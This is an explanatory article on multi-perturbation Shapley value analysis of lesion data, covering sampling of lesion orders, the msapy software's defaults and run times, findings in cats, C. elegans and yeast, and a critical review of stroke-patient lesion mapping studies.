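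At the other extreme, if each element adds a fixed amount whatever else is intact, every order gives the same drops and one order is enough. The number of orders needed therefore depends on how strongly the elements interact, which the investigator usually doesn't know beforehand. But the investigator can estimate *s* from the recorded drops, and so report a standard error for each contribution without further measurements.

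Sampling doesn't reduce the work in small systems. A thousand orders over ten elements involve 10,000 removals, but only 1,024 configurations exist, so measuring them all takes less work. With 1,000 orders, sampling starts to reduce the work at 14 elements.

| Elements | All configurations | Removals in 1,000 orders |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 10,000 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 14,000 |
| 52 | 4.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 52,000 |
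| 100 | 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> | 100,000 |
| 256 | 1.2 × 10<sup>77</sup> | 256,000 |

*Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (Keinan et al., 2006) introduced variants of MSA that scale to large networks. Earlier versions needed the performance of every configuration, or at least an approximation of it, which limited them to small networks. The paper tested the new variants on neurocontrollers, artificial networks that steer simulated agents, which in this case had to forage for food. The largest neurocontroller had 100 elements.

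### Getting more from each order

People who use the Shapley value to explain the output of machine-learning models face the same number of combinations, with input features in place of brain regions. Geoffrey Holmes, a computer scientist at the University of Waikato, and his co-authors warn that plain random sampling of orders can converge slowly. One remedy is to run each sampled order both forwards and backwards. The software library SHAP does this, and according to its documentation, one such pair gives exact values for any model whose features interact at most two at a time.

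The reason is that averaging an order with its reverse always splits a pair's joint effect equally, as the Shapley value does. With the two backups, whichever joins first receives all the credit, so an order and its reverse average to exactly 1/2 each. Two independent random orders would start with the same backup half the time, giving it all the credit in both.

One pair of orders is no longer enough when three elements interact. In the system that needs C and one of A and B, the order A, B, C and its reverse give A 0, B 1/2 and C 1/2. Over many samples, pairing still halves the variance of the estimate for C and reduces that for A by a fifth, compared with the same number of unpaired orders. *Shapley Values* (2025), a mathematical review of such approximations, calls this technique paired sampling.

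### The msapy package

Kayson Fakhar and Shrey Dixit wrote the msapy package at the University Medical Center Hamburg-Eppendorf. Piwheels' *msapy* page dates the first version to 31 October 2021, version 1.0.0 to March 2022 and version 1.7.3 to July 2025. The latest version on PyPI is 1.7.4, signed on 24 November 2026, which requires Python 3.11 or newer. The package is free under the permissive MIT licence, and the *MSA* page of EBRAINS, a European platform for brain research, lists it among the platform's tools. It has few users so far, and Ecosyste.ms' *msapy* page counted 41 downloads in a month.

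The user supplies a list of elements, a scoring function and the number of orders to sample. The elements can be names, numbers, or pairs of numbers that stand for connections. The scoring function must take a list of lesioned elements, run the system without them and return its performance. Everything specific to the system goes into this function, including what counts as a lesion and what the score should be when every element is lesioned.

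*Getting Started*, a tutorial for msapy, uses a system of four elements, A to D, which add on average 50, 100, 200 and −30 to its activity. Each amount varies randomly by about 1 from run to run. The scoring function takes a list of lesions and adds up the amounts for the elements not on it. The user passes this function to msapy with the four names and a request for 1,000 orders. The software returns a table with a column for each element and a row for each order, and the average of each column is that element's contribution.

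| Element | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50.45 |
| B | 100 | 99.92 |
| C | 200 | 199.60 |
| D | −30 | −30.13 |

This shows how to use the software but is an easy test of the sampling. The four elements don't interact, so a single ordering of them would give the exact values if the system had no noise.

Four elements have only 24 orders, and the code in msapy's *Get shapley table* discards repeats, so a user who asks for 1,000 orders gets at most 24 rows. All 24 rows give the exact answer if the system has no noise. If the system is noisy, asking for more orders won't average out the noise, but the scoring function can do so by repeating each measurement and returning the mean.

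In msapy's *Make permutation space*, Fakhar and Dixit suggest using about 1,000 orders for a larger system, but say they "didn't check it systematically". The imaginary system of 256 elements suggests that this can be too few. msapy draws its orders independently, but its main function also accepts a ready-made list, so a user could get the benefit of pairing by supplying a list that includes each order and its reverse.

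The main function has two options for computing the terms of the interaction formula. One keeps a pair of elements together, and the other keeps a chosen element lesioned throughout. The function in msapy's *Network interaction 2d* uses the formula to fill a symmetric table of interactions for all pairs, or the pairs the user selects. It works only when the score is a single number.

When only contributions are calculated, the scoring function can return many numbers, such as the system's activity at successive moments. The software calculates each element's contribution to each number, and Fakhar and Dixit call that set of contributions the element's *Shapley mode*. The same lesions are used for all the numbers, so the system needs no extra runs. In msapy's *MSA TimeSeries*, they simulate 30 elements that each produce a wave, and measure the summed signal at 200 time steps. Each element's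 Shapley mode reproduces its own wave exactly. When they pass the sum through a curve that flattens high and low values, the contributions still rise and fall with the waves but no longer equal them.

They then show that the 30 contributions add up to the whole signal at every time step, and take this as proof that the algorithm works perfectly. But the sum would have matched after sampling just one order, however inaccurate the individual contributions were, because each order satisfies the efficiency condition. msapy's *Estimate causal influences* makes a similar mistake. It tells users that if the contributions don't sum to the intact value, one possible cause is that they sampled too few orders. That gap can arise when the fully lesioned system's score isn't zero, but not from sampling too few orders.

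That last function measures how much each element contributes to the activity of every other element. In a chain where A drives B and B drives C, A can contribute to C without being directly connected to it. The function runs a separate MSA for each target, so a network of 50 elements takes about 50 times as long as one ordinary analysis.

### What a run costs

Almost all the time goes into running the system, so the total time is roughly the number of runs multiplied by the length of each. msapy's *Interface* gives timings for ten elements and 1,000 orders, with a scoring function that takes one second. Measuring the 1,024 distinct configurations took 1,020 seconds one at a time, and 63 or 65 seconds on 16 processor cores, depending on which of two tools distributed the work.

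Those timings don't apply to the default settings in the 2025 source code. By default, msapy reruns the system after every removal and stores none of the results, which saves memory. It also runs on one core even if the user requests several. The same example would then take about 10,000 runs in sequence, or two and three-quarter hours instead of about a minute. The user has to turn off the "lazy" setting for msapy to measure each configuration once, as its *Take contributions* describes, and spread the runs over several cores.

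The setting matters less for large systems, where different orders seldom pass through the same configuration. Fakhar and Hilgetag trained a network to play a video game and sampled 1,000 orders for removing its 19 neurons and 51 connections. This gave about 70,000 configurations, one for each removal. The 19 neurons alone have 524,288 possible configurations.

A much larger analysis covered the 256 experts of a language model, which are parallel sub-networks that divide the model's work between them. It used 1,000 orders and took just under nine days on a single A100, a graphics processor for AI work. With 256 removals per order, that is up to 256,000 evaluations of the model, or about one every three seconds. Nothing in msapy's code would reduce that number by much. The default mode runs every evaluation, and reusing stored results would avoid only about 1 per cent of them, mostly those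 with nearly all or nearly none of the experts lesioned.

Computing interactions the same way is not feasible at this scale. The formula requires one analysis for each of the 32,640 pairs, with the two experts treated as a single unit, and another for each expert with that expert lesioned. Each analysis takes nine days on one processor, so all of them would take about 800 years.

One way to save runs would be to abandon an order once performance reaches its floor and assume that the remaining drops are zero. If the model failed after losing a third of its experts, this would avoid about two thirds of the runs. However, it would miss any paradoxical effect in which a later lesion restored the function.

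Another approach samples orders in two stages, a few for all the elements and then many more for those that seem to matter. An element that makes a difference in only one order in 256 has a 68 per cent chance of showing no effect in the first 100, so a short first stage can discard elements that do contribute. Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou's *Neuron Shapley* (2020) replaces the fixed stages with a bandit algorithm, which keeps sampling only the neurons that it can't yet place in or out of the most important group. Fakhar and Dixit list the code for that method as a possible addition to msapy.

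## What did it find in cats, worms and yeast?

Cats, worms and yeast were the first living things that researchers studied with MSA. In all three, experimenters had chosen which elements to lesion together. The systems were small, with four brain regions in cats, eight pairs of neurons in worms and five genes in yeast.

When Keinan and colleagues introduced the method in 2004, they applied it to data from cats and to a computer model of the circuit that controls swimming in the lamprey, an eel-like fish. The contributions calculated for the lamprey hold for the real fish only as far as the model is accurate.

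### Visual attention in cats

A cat normally turns towards anything new that appears in its field of view. This response depends on the posterior parietal cortex and the superior colliculus on each side of the brain. The regions on each side mostly serve the opposite half of space.

Experimenters can switch off these regions with cryoloops, small loops of tubing that cool the tissue they touch. *Application of Parallel Factor Analysis (PARAFAC) to electrophysiological data* describes a design with four conditions: both parietal cortices warm, only the left cooled, only the right cooled, and both cooled. Because cooling is reversible, the same cat can go through all four conditions many times, which suits MSA's assumption that the order of the lesions doesn't matter.

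Hilgetag and colleagues (2001), in *Neural mechanisms of spatial attention in the cat*, deactivated either the parietal cortex or the superior colliculus on one side. The cats then ignored every new visual stimulus in the opposite half of space, a disorder known as neglect. When they deactivated the same structure on both sides, the cats responded again. Payne, Lomber and colleagues (2003), in *Cancellation of visuoparietal lesion-induced spatial neglect*, found that a permanent parietal lesion on one side also caused neglect, and that cooling the matching region on the other side cancelled it. Blindness is therefore an unlikely explanation, because switching off more of the visual system should not restore sight.

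The usual explanation is that the two hemispheres compete by inhibiting each other. *Seeing without a Scene*, a 2024 review, describes this idea in connection with Sprague's experiments. Damage on the right weakens the response to the left half of space and frees the left hemisphere from inhibition. The left hemisphere then inhibits what remains of the right even more strongly. Silencing the left hemisphere removes that extra inhibition, so the surviving parts of the right can work again.

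Sprague's own results fit this account. *Effect of Eye Patching in Rehabilitation of Hemispatial Neglect* notes that his cats also partly recovered when he left both colliculi in place and cut only the fibres that join them, which suggests that some of the inhibition travels along those fibres. Hilgetag and colleagues also built a simple mathematical model from the known connections of the cat's cortex and midbrain, and used it to simulate normal, impaired and restored behaviour.

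Keinan, Kaufman, Sachs and colleagues (2004), in *Fair localization of function via multi-lesion analysis*, applied MSA to lesion and cooling experiments on attention in cats. Zavaglia and Hilgetag (2016), in *Causal functional contributions and interactions in the attention network of the brain*, later analysed such data in more depth. They measured how much the parietal cortex and the superior colliculus on each side contributed to orienting to the left half of space. The two regions on the right made the strongest positive contributions, while those on the left made negative ones. Interactions were redundant between regions in the same hemisphere and synergistic between hemispheres.

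A version with one element per hemisphere shows that most of these signs follow from the reversal itself. Suppose a cat orients to the left normally (a score of 1) unless only its right hemisphere has a lesion, when it doesn't orient at all (0). These are the scores of the opponents in the first section, with the right hemisphere as A and the left as B. The right hemisphere changes nothing if it joins first and raises performance from 0 to 1 if it joins second, so its contribution is 1/2. The left hemisphere lowers performance from 1 to 0 if it joins first and changes nothing if it joins second, so its contribution is −1/2. Their interaction is 0 − 0 − (−1) = +1, which is synergy.

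Anyone who knew that a second deactivation restores orienting could therefore have predicted a positive contribution from the right side, a negative one from the left, and synergy between them. In this simplified version, a cat with both hemispheres lesioned orients as well as an intact one, so the two contributions sum to zero and can't be percentages of the function.

The redundancy within a hemisphere is harder to foresee. When the left hemisphere is intact, deactivating either region on the right causes severe neglect, so both regions seem necessary and their interaction is positive. If their overall interaction is negative, the redundancy must come from configurations in which the left hemisphere is also damaged. Zavaglia and Hilgetag had to predict performance in the configurations nobody had measured, so the strength of this finding depends partly on how many of the configurations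 with damage on both sides had real data.

They also tested how data errors would affect the results, and found MSA sensitive to categorical changes but insensitive to gradual ones. The weights in the Shapley value explain this. With four elements, an error in a single configuration shifts each contribution by a twelfth or a quarter of the error. An error of 5 points on a 100-point scale therefore moves a contribution by at most 1.25 points. Recording complete neglect for a configuration in which the cat behaves normally moves the contributions by between 8 and 25 points.

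The negative contributions imply that disrupting the left hemisphere could relieve neglect of the left side, or even improve a healthy brain's attention to that side. Earlier experiments in people had found evidence of both effects. Hilgetag, Théoret and Pascual-Leone reported in 2001 that magnetic pulses over one parietal cortex enhanced attention to the same side of space. Koch and colleagues reported in 2012 that stimulating the left hemisphere sped up recovery from neglect. Zavaglia and Hilgetag cite both experiments, which agree with their analysis but don't test it, because they came first.

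### Chemical attraction in worms

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* finds food by moving towards higher concentrations of certain chemicals, a behaviour called chemotaxis. In 1991, Cornelia Bargmann and Robert Horvitz studied it by killing sensory neurons with a laser and then testing the worms. Kaufman and colleagues reanalysed the results with MSA. They treated eight of the worm's 16 pairs of chemical-sensing neurons as the elements, and each lesion killed both members of a pair.

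Each test used an agar plate with an attractant on one side and a control spot on the other. The score was the number of times a worm reached the peak of the attractant minus the number of times it reached the control spot, so a worm with no preference would score about zero. The four attractants were serotonin, chlorine, biotin (a vitamin) and cAMP (a molecule that carries signals in cells), and each counted as a separate task. A statistical model supplied the scores for the 225 configurations that Bargmann and Horvitz had not tested.

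The neuron pair ASE had the largest contribution for every attractant. Bargmann and Horvitz had already reached this conclusion without any calculation, but MSA also measured how much the other pairs mattered for each attractant. Contributions were spread most evenly for serotonin and were comparatively localized for cAMP. Kaufman and colleagues scaled the contributions to add up to 1 for each attractant, so the figures show how the neurons divide a task but not how strongly an attractant draws the worm.

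The ASH pair had a negative contribution, meaning that worms would on average do better without it. This fits experiments published in 2002, which had shown that ASH helps worms avoid toxic chemicals. MSA found evidence of that role in data that recorded only how well worms approached attractants, but as with the cats, the independent evidence came first.

ASE and ASH had a negative interaction for serotonin, biotin and cAMP. Kaufman and colleagues interpret this as mutual suppression, since each pair of neurons contributes less when the other is intact. They predict that ASE will counteract avoidance when ASH is highly active. The interaction counts as redundancy under the definition in the second section, but "functional overlap" is an odd description of two pairs with opposite effects.

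The prediction goes further than the number supports. Suppose a worm scores 1 with ASE alone, 0.7 with both pairs, and 0 without ASE. The interaction is 0.7 − 1 − 0 = −0.3, even though only ASH suppresses attraction in this example. ASH has no effect when ASE is missing because there is no attraction to reduce. The interaction is symmetric, so we can't tell from it which pair acts on the other. A direct test would be to kill ASE and measure whether the worms flee a repellent more strongly, but the 1991 scores all measure attraction.

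Kaufman and colleagues then looked for patterns in the table of contributions, which has a row for each attractant and a column for each pair of neurons. They used singular value decomposition, a method that rebuilds a table from as few underlying patterns as possible. Two patterns accounted for 96 per cent of the variance. ADF, ASG and ASH played similar roles across the attractants, as did ASI, ASK and ADL, while ASE and ASJ each stood apart. (A table with four rows has at most four such patterns, so needing only two is less striking than it would be for a larger one.)

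The clearest disagreement with the original study concerned the attractant chlorine, which Bargmann and Horvitz had thought worms process in much the same way as cAMP and biotin. The calculated contributions were similar for cAMP and biotin but quite different for chlorine. Some of that difference could come from errors in the statistical model, whose accuracy varied with the attractant. Measuring more of the missing configurations for chlorine would settle the question.

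### DNA repair in yeast

Ultraviolet light damages DNA, and a damaged spot can stall the machinery that copies it. Yeast cells have a system called post-replication repair that lets copying continue. A ring-shaped protein called PCNA normally slides along the DNA and holds the copying enzyme, a polymerase, in place. When copying stalls, the cell modifies the ring, and a different polymerase takes over and copies past the damage.

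Kaufman and colleagues studied five genes in this system. *RAD18* is needed to modify the ring, and *REV3* codes for one of the alternative polymerases. The other three, *ELG1*, *RAD24* and *CTF18*, code for proteins resembling part of the complex that loads the ring onto DNA. The researchers deleted the genes in various combinations, exposed the yeast to ultraviolet light and counted the surviving colonies relative to ordinary yeast.

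*RAD18* and *REV3* contributed the most. The three loader genes also contributed, but by very different amounts, with only 4 per cent for *CTF18*. MSA added these unequal shares to what the qualitative reading had shown.

To find out which genes work together, Kaufman and colleagues used their companion method, the functional influence network. It writes performance as a sum over groups of genes,

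*F*(*S*) = Σ<sub>*T*⊆*S*</sub> *a*(*T*),

where *S* is the set of intact genes, *T* runs over every group within it, and *a*(*T*) is the group's weight (its dividend), which counts only while all its genes are intact. After the method dropped the minor terms, six of the 32 remained, enough to predict performance nearly as well as the full formula.

| Genes that must all be intact | Weight |
|---|---|
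| *RAD18*, *REV3* | 0.26 |
| *RAD18*, *RAD24* | 0.17 |
| *RAD18*, *ELG1* | 0.12 |
| *RAD18*, *REV3*, *RAD24* | 0.20 |
| *RAD18*, *REV3*, *ELG1* | 0.15 |
| *RAD18*, *RAD24*, *ELG1* | 0.10 |

The weights add up to 1, the survival of ordinary yeast. If *REV3* and *ELG1* are both missing, only the second term is left, and the formula predicts a survival of 0.17. *CTF18* doesn't appear because its 4 per cent was spread over many terms, each too small to keep.

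The formula also shows how the two ways of scoring a gene differ. The loss from a single knockout is the sum of all the terms that contain the gene. The Shapley value divides each term's weight equally among its genes. *RAD18*, for example, receives half of each of the first three weights and a third of each of the last three, for a total of 0.275 + 0.15 = 0.425.

| Gene | Survival lost when it alone is deleted | Contribution |
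|---|---|---|
| *RAD18* | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| *REV3* | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| *RAD24* | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| *ELG1* | 0.37 | 0.14 |

Both columns come from the shortened formula, whereas Kaufman and colleagues calculated their published contributions from the full set of measured and predicted results. The losses from single knockouts add up to 2.45 times the whole function, because they count each term once for every gene in it. But the two columns rank the genes in the same order. All six weights are positive, so these four genes behave as partners rather than backups, and knocking out one partner is enough to show that it matters. In this system, multiple knockouts were mainly useful for revealing which genes could work without which others.

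That information led to two hypotheses. *RAD24* and *ELG1* each support some survival together with *RAD18* even when *REV3* is missing. If they do this by loading the ring for a polymerase, at least one other polymerase must be involved. Kaufman and colleagues suggest the one that *RAD30* encodes, which biologists already knew to depend on *RAD18*. Deleting both *RAD30* and *REV3* would test this. If *RAD30* encodes the only other polymerase involved, *RAD24* and *ELG1* should then make no difference to survival.

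The other hypothesis is that either the cell has other loaders or the polymerase can do some of its work without one. It is based on the largest term, in which *RAD18* and *REV3* account for 0.26 of survival without any of the three loaders. Both hypotheses depend on the weights of individual terms, which are more vulnerable to prediction errors than the contributions are. They also concern only function, because two genes can share a term even if their proteins never touch.

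### How much do single knockouts miss?

In *Can single knockouts accurately single out gene functions?* (2008), Deutscher, Meilijson and colleagues used a computer model of yeast metabolism to study how wrong biologists are likely to be if they rely only on single knockouts. The model contains 619 genes, most of which code for enzymes that speed up particular chemical reactions.

The model uses flux balance analysis, which calculates the reaction rates that produce the most growth, given the available nutrients and the condition that the cell uses up every intermediate substance as fast as it makes it. Deleting a gene switches off the reactions that depend on its enzyme, and the model then calculates the best rates still possible. Deutscher and colleagues used estimated MSA, with between 100,000 and a million simulated experiments. They also repeated the analysis for 41 separate tasks, each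 to make one ingredient of the cell, such as an amino acid or a lipid.

| Measure | Single knockouts | Multiple knockouts |
|---|---|---|
| Genes that contribute to growth | 131 | 215 |
| Share of growth credited to essential genes | 96% | 94.8% |
| Genes that contribute to at least one of the 41 tasks | 148 | 341 |
| Links between a gene and a task | 970 | more than 2,600 |

Deutscher and colleagues conclude that single knockouts miss at least 33 per cent of the genes that contribute to growth. Their counts imply 39 per cent, because single knockouts find only 131 of the 215 contributing genes. However, the missed genes contribute very little. The 101 essential genes, whose loss is fatal on its own, account for almost all of the growth.

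Part of that result follows from how the Shapley value treats backups. Suppose a function needs *m* essential genes and at least one of two backup genes. A backup makes a difference only if it joins after all the essential genes and before the other backup, so an essential gene receives *m* + 3 times as much as a backup. In the three-element example in the second section, *m* was 1, and each backup received a quarter as much as the essential element. With 101 essential genes, the ratio is 104 to 1.

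Under the Banzhaf value, which weights all coalitions equally, the ratio would be 3 to 1 for any number of essential genes. The missing genes' contributions are therefore small partly because of the chosen average. However, Deutscher and colleagues report that their results remained qualitatively similar under other averages in the same family.

Single knockouts did much worse on the separate tasks than on growth. In some tasks, they identified only 20 per cent of the contributing genes, and those genes accounted for only 40 per cent of the total contribution. Deutscher and colleagues explain that growth requires every ingredient at once, so a gene essential for any one ingredient is also essential for growth. Growth therefore has many essential genes, while a single ingredient may have few. Making amino acids involved the most genes and the most overlap between them.

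They also say that each gene takes part in many more tasks according to the multiple knockouts. But their totals show only a modest increase, from an average of 6.6 tasks per contributing gene to about 7.6. The number of genes per task rises more, from about 24 to about 63.

To check whether the extra links were meaningful, Deutscher and colleagues grouped the 41 tasks by the genes they had in common. The amino acids grouped together, as did the pyrimidines (a class of DNA and RNA building blocks), when the analysis used multiple knockouts but not when it used single ones. This shows that multiple knockouts recover more of the model's organization. However, the model already contained the chemical pathways that link those substances, so the check provides little evidence about whether living yeast uses them in the same way.

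The model probably also exaggerates how much backup a real cell has. After every knockout it finds the best possible rearrangement of the remaining reactions, which a living cell may not manage. Deutscher and colleagues acknowledge that such models tend to overestimate what an organism can do, and put the models' success rate at 70 to 90 per cent, depending on the organism and the type of prediction. If some of the backup routes don't work in practice, single knockouts would reveal more in real yeast than they do in the model. However, the statistical test for counting a gene as a contributor was conservative, so it may have missed some real contributors.

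Evidence from living yeast is more limited. Deutscher and colleagues cite an experiment that tested some 600,000 pairs of genes and found that deleting both genes was fatal for about 4,000 of them, or 0.65 per cent. These fatal pairs involved about 1,000 genes, almost none of them essential alone. Deutscher and colleagues also cite 2007 work by Shlomi and colleagues that used double knockouts to assign functions to genes. It supported some of the results with auxotrophy experiments, which test whether a mutant can grow without a particular nutrient. Those experiments come closest to a later test of this approach, although they concerned double knockouts and not Shapley values.

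Deleting genes in pairs may not be enough. Deutscher and colleagues calculated contributions from only those orders in which a gene is among the last *k* to be restored, so that no more than *k* genes are missing when its effect is measured. With *k* = 1, this gives the single-knockout result. They found that accurate results required a *k* between 4 and 10, depending on the task. For some tasks, about 100,000 experiments were enough. Biologists had already tested more gene pairs than that, but each of these experiments would require a yeast strain with several genes deleted.

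## What did it find in stroke patients, and can those findings be trusted?

Experimenters can't choose where to damage a human brain, so the human studies rely on strokes. In most strokes, a clot blocks an artery and the tissue it feeds dies, while in the rest a blood vessel bursts. Each patient has one pattern of damage and one set of symptoms, and researchers treat a few dozen or a few hundred patients as a lesion experiment.

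### How patients become a game

Researchers outline the damage on a patient's brain scan, fit the scan to a standard atlas, and calculate how much of each atlas region the damage covers. Each patient then counts as one configuration, and a clinical score measures its performance. Researchers often use the National Institutes of Health Stroke Scale (NIHSS), a bedside examination scored from 0 (no symptoms) to 42. MSA needs a score that rises with ability, so researchers invert the scale.

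MSA treats an element as either intact or lesioned, so the damage percentages need a cut-off. This is usually the region's median among patients with some damage there. Suppose five patients have damage to 2, 5, 10, 40 and 90 per cent of a region. The median is 10, so the region counts as lesioned in the last two patients and intact in the first two. In another region, where damage tends to be more extensive, the median might be 50, and a patient with 40 per cent damage would count as having that region intact. This rule gives every region a reasonable number of lesioned cases, but there is no biological reason why a region should stop working at the median.

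Many studies also treat all the tissue outside the chosen regions as a single element, the "rest of the brain". If its contribution is large, the researchers have left out something important. A statistical model trained on the patients' data then predicts performance for configurations of damage that no patient had, as in the worm and yeast studies.

### From neglect to the whole stroke scale

Kaufman and colleagues proposed this use of MSA in 2005, and Kaufman, Serfaty and colleagues tried it in *Multiperturbation analysis of distributed neural networks* (2009). They analyzed damage to 11 brain regions in 23 patients with right-hemisphere strokes, along with the patients' scores on line bisection, a test for neglect in which the patient marks the middle of a line. For each combination of damaged regions that no patient had, they predicted a score from those of the patients with the most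 similar damage. Four regions mattered most, three in or near the parietal lobe and one in the thalamus, a relay structure deep in the brain.

*Mapping causal functional contributions derived from the clinical assessment of brain damage* (Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues, 2015) analysed a larger group of 148 patients, all examined within 12 hours of a stroke. It divided each hemisphere into eight large regions and used the total NIHSS score. Deep structures made particularly important contributions.

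In 2016, Zavaglia and colleagues used the same patients to test which settings work best for MSA. The best combination was a linear support vector machine trained on data in which they had already used the median cut-off to label each region intact or lesioned. This predictor gives each region a weight, adds up the weights of the intact regions, and bases its prediction on the total. The sampled version of MSA gave almost the same contributions as the full calculation, which is unsurprising with only 256 configurations per hemisphere.

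Toba, Zavaglia and colleagues (2017) also studied neglect in *Game theoretical mapping of causal interactions underlying visuo‐spatial attention*. They studied 25 patients and chose five regions of the right cortex that brain imaging and magnetic stimulation had already linked to attention. The main contributors were the intraparietal sulcus, the temporoparietal junction and the inferior frontal gyrus, and these regions interacted synergistically.

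That synergy suggested that the fibres between the regions might matter too. In *Game theoretical mapping of white matter contributions to visuospatial attention*, Toba, Zavaglia and colleagues (2020) therefore analysed 11 bundles of white matter, the brain's long-distance wiring, in the same 25 patients. They had no scans of the fibres, so they laid each patient's lesion over an atlas to estimate how much of each bundle was lost. Besides line bisection, they used two cancellation tests, in which patients cross out letters or drawings of bells scattered over a page.

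In all three tests, the optic radiations and the inferior fronto-occipital fasciculus had positive contributions, while the anterior cingulum had a negative one. Other bundles helped or hindered depending on the test.

These results call for caution for two reasons. First, the optic radiations carry visual signals to the cortex, so a lesion there can blind a patient to the left half of the visual field. Six of the 25 patients had this blindness, including the four who placed the middle of the line furthest to the right. The optic radiations' contribution may therefore partly reflect sight instead of attention. Second, Toba and colleagues began with six bundles and added the other five after preliminary analyses suggested that something was missing. Using the same patients to choose the elements and to measure their contributions makes it easier to mistake chance patterns for findings.

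### Narrowing down a whole atlas

All these studies began with a short list of regions, so they couldn't measure the separate contribution of any region outside it, however much that region mattered. Malherbe, Cheng and colleagues, in *Game-theoretical mapping of fundamental brain functions based on lesion deficits* (2021), used data from 394 acute stroke patients and started with 294 regions and tracts, plus the rest of the brain. They split the NIHSS into four parts: language and consciousness, movement of the right limbs, movement of the left limbs, and a mixed group they called extinction and inattention.

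They first screened the regions with conventional lesion-symptom mapping, which tests each point in the brain separately. This left between 64 and 143 regions for each part of the scale. They then used a procedure called *iterative estimated MSA*:

1. Tune the predictor until it predicts the patients' scores as well as possible.
2. Draw a new sample of patients from the original group at random, allowing repeats. Train the predictor on it and run estimated MSA with 1,000 orders, using predicted scores as the performances. Do this for 1,000 samples. The average over the samples is a region's contribution, and the spread gives its standard error. (This resampling is called a bootstrap.)
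3. Remove the region with the smallest contribution and merge it into the rest of the brain.
4. Repeat all three steps until the regions left are the smallest set for which the rest of the brain makes no significant contribution.

Five regions remained for movement of the left limbs, all in the right hemisphere. The largest contribution, 0.27 on a normalized scale, came from the posterior limb of the internal capsule, a dense band of fibres that links the cortex to the brainstem and spinal cord. Ten regions remained for the right limbs, with the largest contribution from the part of the left motor cortex that controls the arm. Seventeen regions remained for language and consciousness, none with a contribution above 0.08.

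Malherbe and colleagues also reported synergy between several pairs of language regions and suggested that it could guide rehabilitation. They counted an interaction as significant if it was larger than its standard error, which is a very weak test. One of their strongest interactions was 1.19, with a standard error of 1.17. The 16 grey matter regions form 120 pairs, and about 38 would pass by chance even if no pair interacted. They found no redundancy, and said this may be because the elimination procedure had already removed regions that overlapped in function.

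Ofir-Geva and colleagues concentrated on a single kind of deficit, weakness of the arm, in 107 patients who had recently had a first stroke.

Toba, Malherbe and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke*, used the iterative procedure without the initial screening. They studied 272 patients six months after a stroke, dividing the brain into 150 regions and tracts plus one element for the rest. Their predictor was a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. One round with all 151 elements requires about 151 million predictions, which is possible only because a trained model makes them.

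Toba and colleagues scored movement of the left limbs as either normal or impaired. Three elements remained, all on the right: the internal capsule, the corticospinal tract (the main pathway from the motor cortex to the spinal cord) and the cortico-ponto-cerebellar tract, which connects the cortex to the cerebellum. The first two were already well known to control movement. The study was meant to test the method on a familiar system, and they acknowledge that this limits its novelty.

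The 2021 and 2025 studies both found the internal capsule important for the left limbs, despite using different patients, atlases and predictors. But the corticospinal tract runs through the internal capsule, so those two elements in the 2025 study are partly the same tissue.

### Damage follows the blood vessels

An artery supplies many regions, so a blockage tends to damage neighbouring ones together. This is a problem for any method that learns from strokes. Suppose a function depends only on region A, and the same artery also supplies region B next to it. The table describes 100 imaginary patients.

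| Damage | Patients | Impaired |
|---|---|---|
| Neither region | 60 | 0 |
| Both regions | 36 | 36 |
| Only A | 3 | 3 |
| Only B | 1 | 0 |

A *univariate* method tests each region separately. For B, it compares the 37 patients who have damage there with the 63 who don't. In the first group 97 per cent are impaired, against 5 per cent in the second, so B looks almost as important as A. A *multivariate* method analyses all the regions together and can use the four patients with damage to only one region, who show that A is responsible.

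In *The first step in modern lesion-deficit analysis*, Nachev (2014) argues that this is the main reason to use multivariate methods. He adds that anyone studying vascular lesions needs them, even to locate a single critical area. Malherbe and colleagues likewise say that methods such as MSA solve the problem if the clinical data are extensive enough.

Without those four patients, the data would fit a function that depends on A alone, on B alone, on both as partners, or on either as a backup for the other. A's contribution would be 1 in the first case, 0 in the second and 1/2 in the other two. The predictor's rule for filling gaps would determine which function is used.

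In 2025, Toba and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by including patients with bleeding in the brain, which can spread beyond the territory of one artery, but only about 10 per cent of their patients had this kind of stroke. They also measured how often damage to the three final elements occurred together. The correlation was strong between the internal capsule and the corticospinal tract and weaker for the other pairs. They concede shared damage might explain the contribution of the cortico-ponto-cerebellar tract.

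### Brains change after a stroke

MSA assigns one performance to each configuration, but a patient's performance can change while the lesion stays the same. Someone who cannot lift an arm on the first day may be able to write with it six months later. The results therefore depend on when patients are examined. The 2016 and 2021 analyses used scores from soon after the stroke, before much recovery was possible. The 2020 study of neglect examined patients between 64 days and almost four years after the stroke.

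The two motor studies suggest that the time since a stroke may matter a lot. In the 2021 study of acute patients, motor cortex on both sides made large contributions, including 0.21 for the right-hemisphere area that controls the left leg. In the 2025 study, which looked at patients six months after a stroke, no region of motor cortex remained in the final set.

Toba and colleagues suggest that patients recover from damage to the motor cortex if the tracts below it are intact. They also offer other explanations. The NIHSS doesn't test fine finger movements, and combining arm and leg scores may hide the role of the cortex. Only ten of the 272 patients had lesions in the group of structures that included the motor and premotor cortex, which may be too few for a predictor to learn from. The rest of the brain, treated as a single element, made no significant contribution, but they warn that grouping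 so many regions together can hide the effect of a small critical one. Examining the same patients soon after the stroke and again six months later would distinguish recovery from these other explanations.

Earlier strokes also make the findings harder to interpret, because the brain may have reorganized before the latest one. In the 2025 study, 18 per cent of patients had had a previous stroke and 39 per cent had damage on both sides. Leaving these patients out changed the results only slightly.

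### The predictor may supply the answer

Most of the performance scores used in a stroke analysis are predictions. The next table compares the number of patients with the number of configurations.

| Study | Patients | Elements | Possible configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Multiperturbation analysis of distributed neural networks*, 2009 | 23 | 11 | 2,048 |
| Zavaglia and colleagues, 2016, right hemisphere | 72 | 8 | 256 |
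| Toba and colleagues, 2017 | 25 | 5 | 32 |
| Toba and colleagues, 2020 | 25 | 11 | 2,048 |
| Malherbe and colleagues, 2021, left limbs | 394 | 64 after screening | 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> |
| Toba and colleagues, 2025 | 272 | 151 | 2.9 × 10<sup>45</sup> |

The large number of missing configurations matters more because many of them don't resemble the patients. In each sampled order of the 2025 study, half of the configurations have at least 76 of the 151 elements completely destroyed, and a person with that much damage would probably be dead. A random forest still predicts a score for such an imaginary brain, because each of its trees assigns the brain to a group of real patients and uses their scores. The contributions then depend on which groups the trees assign it to.

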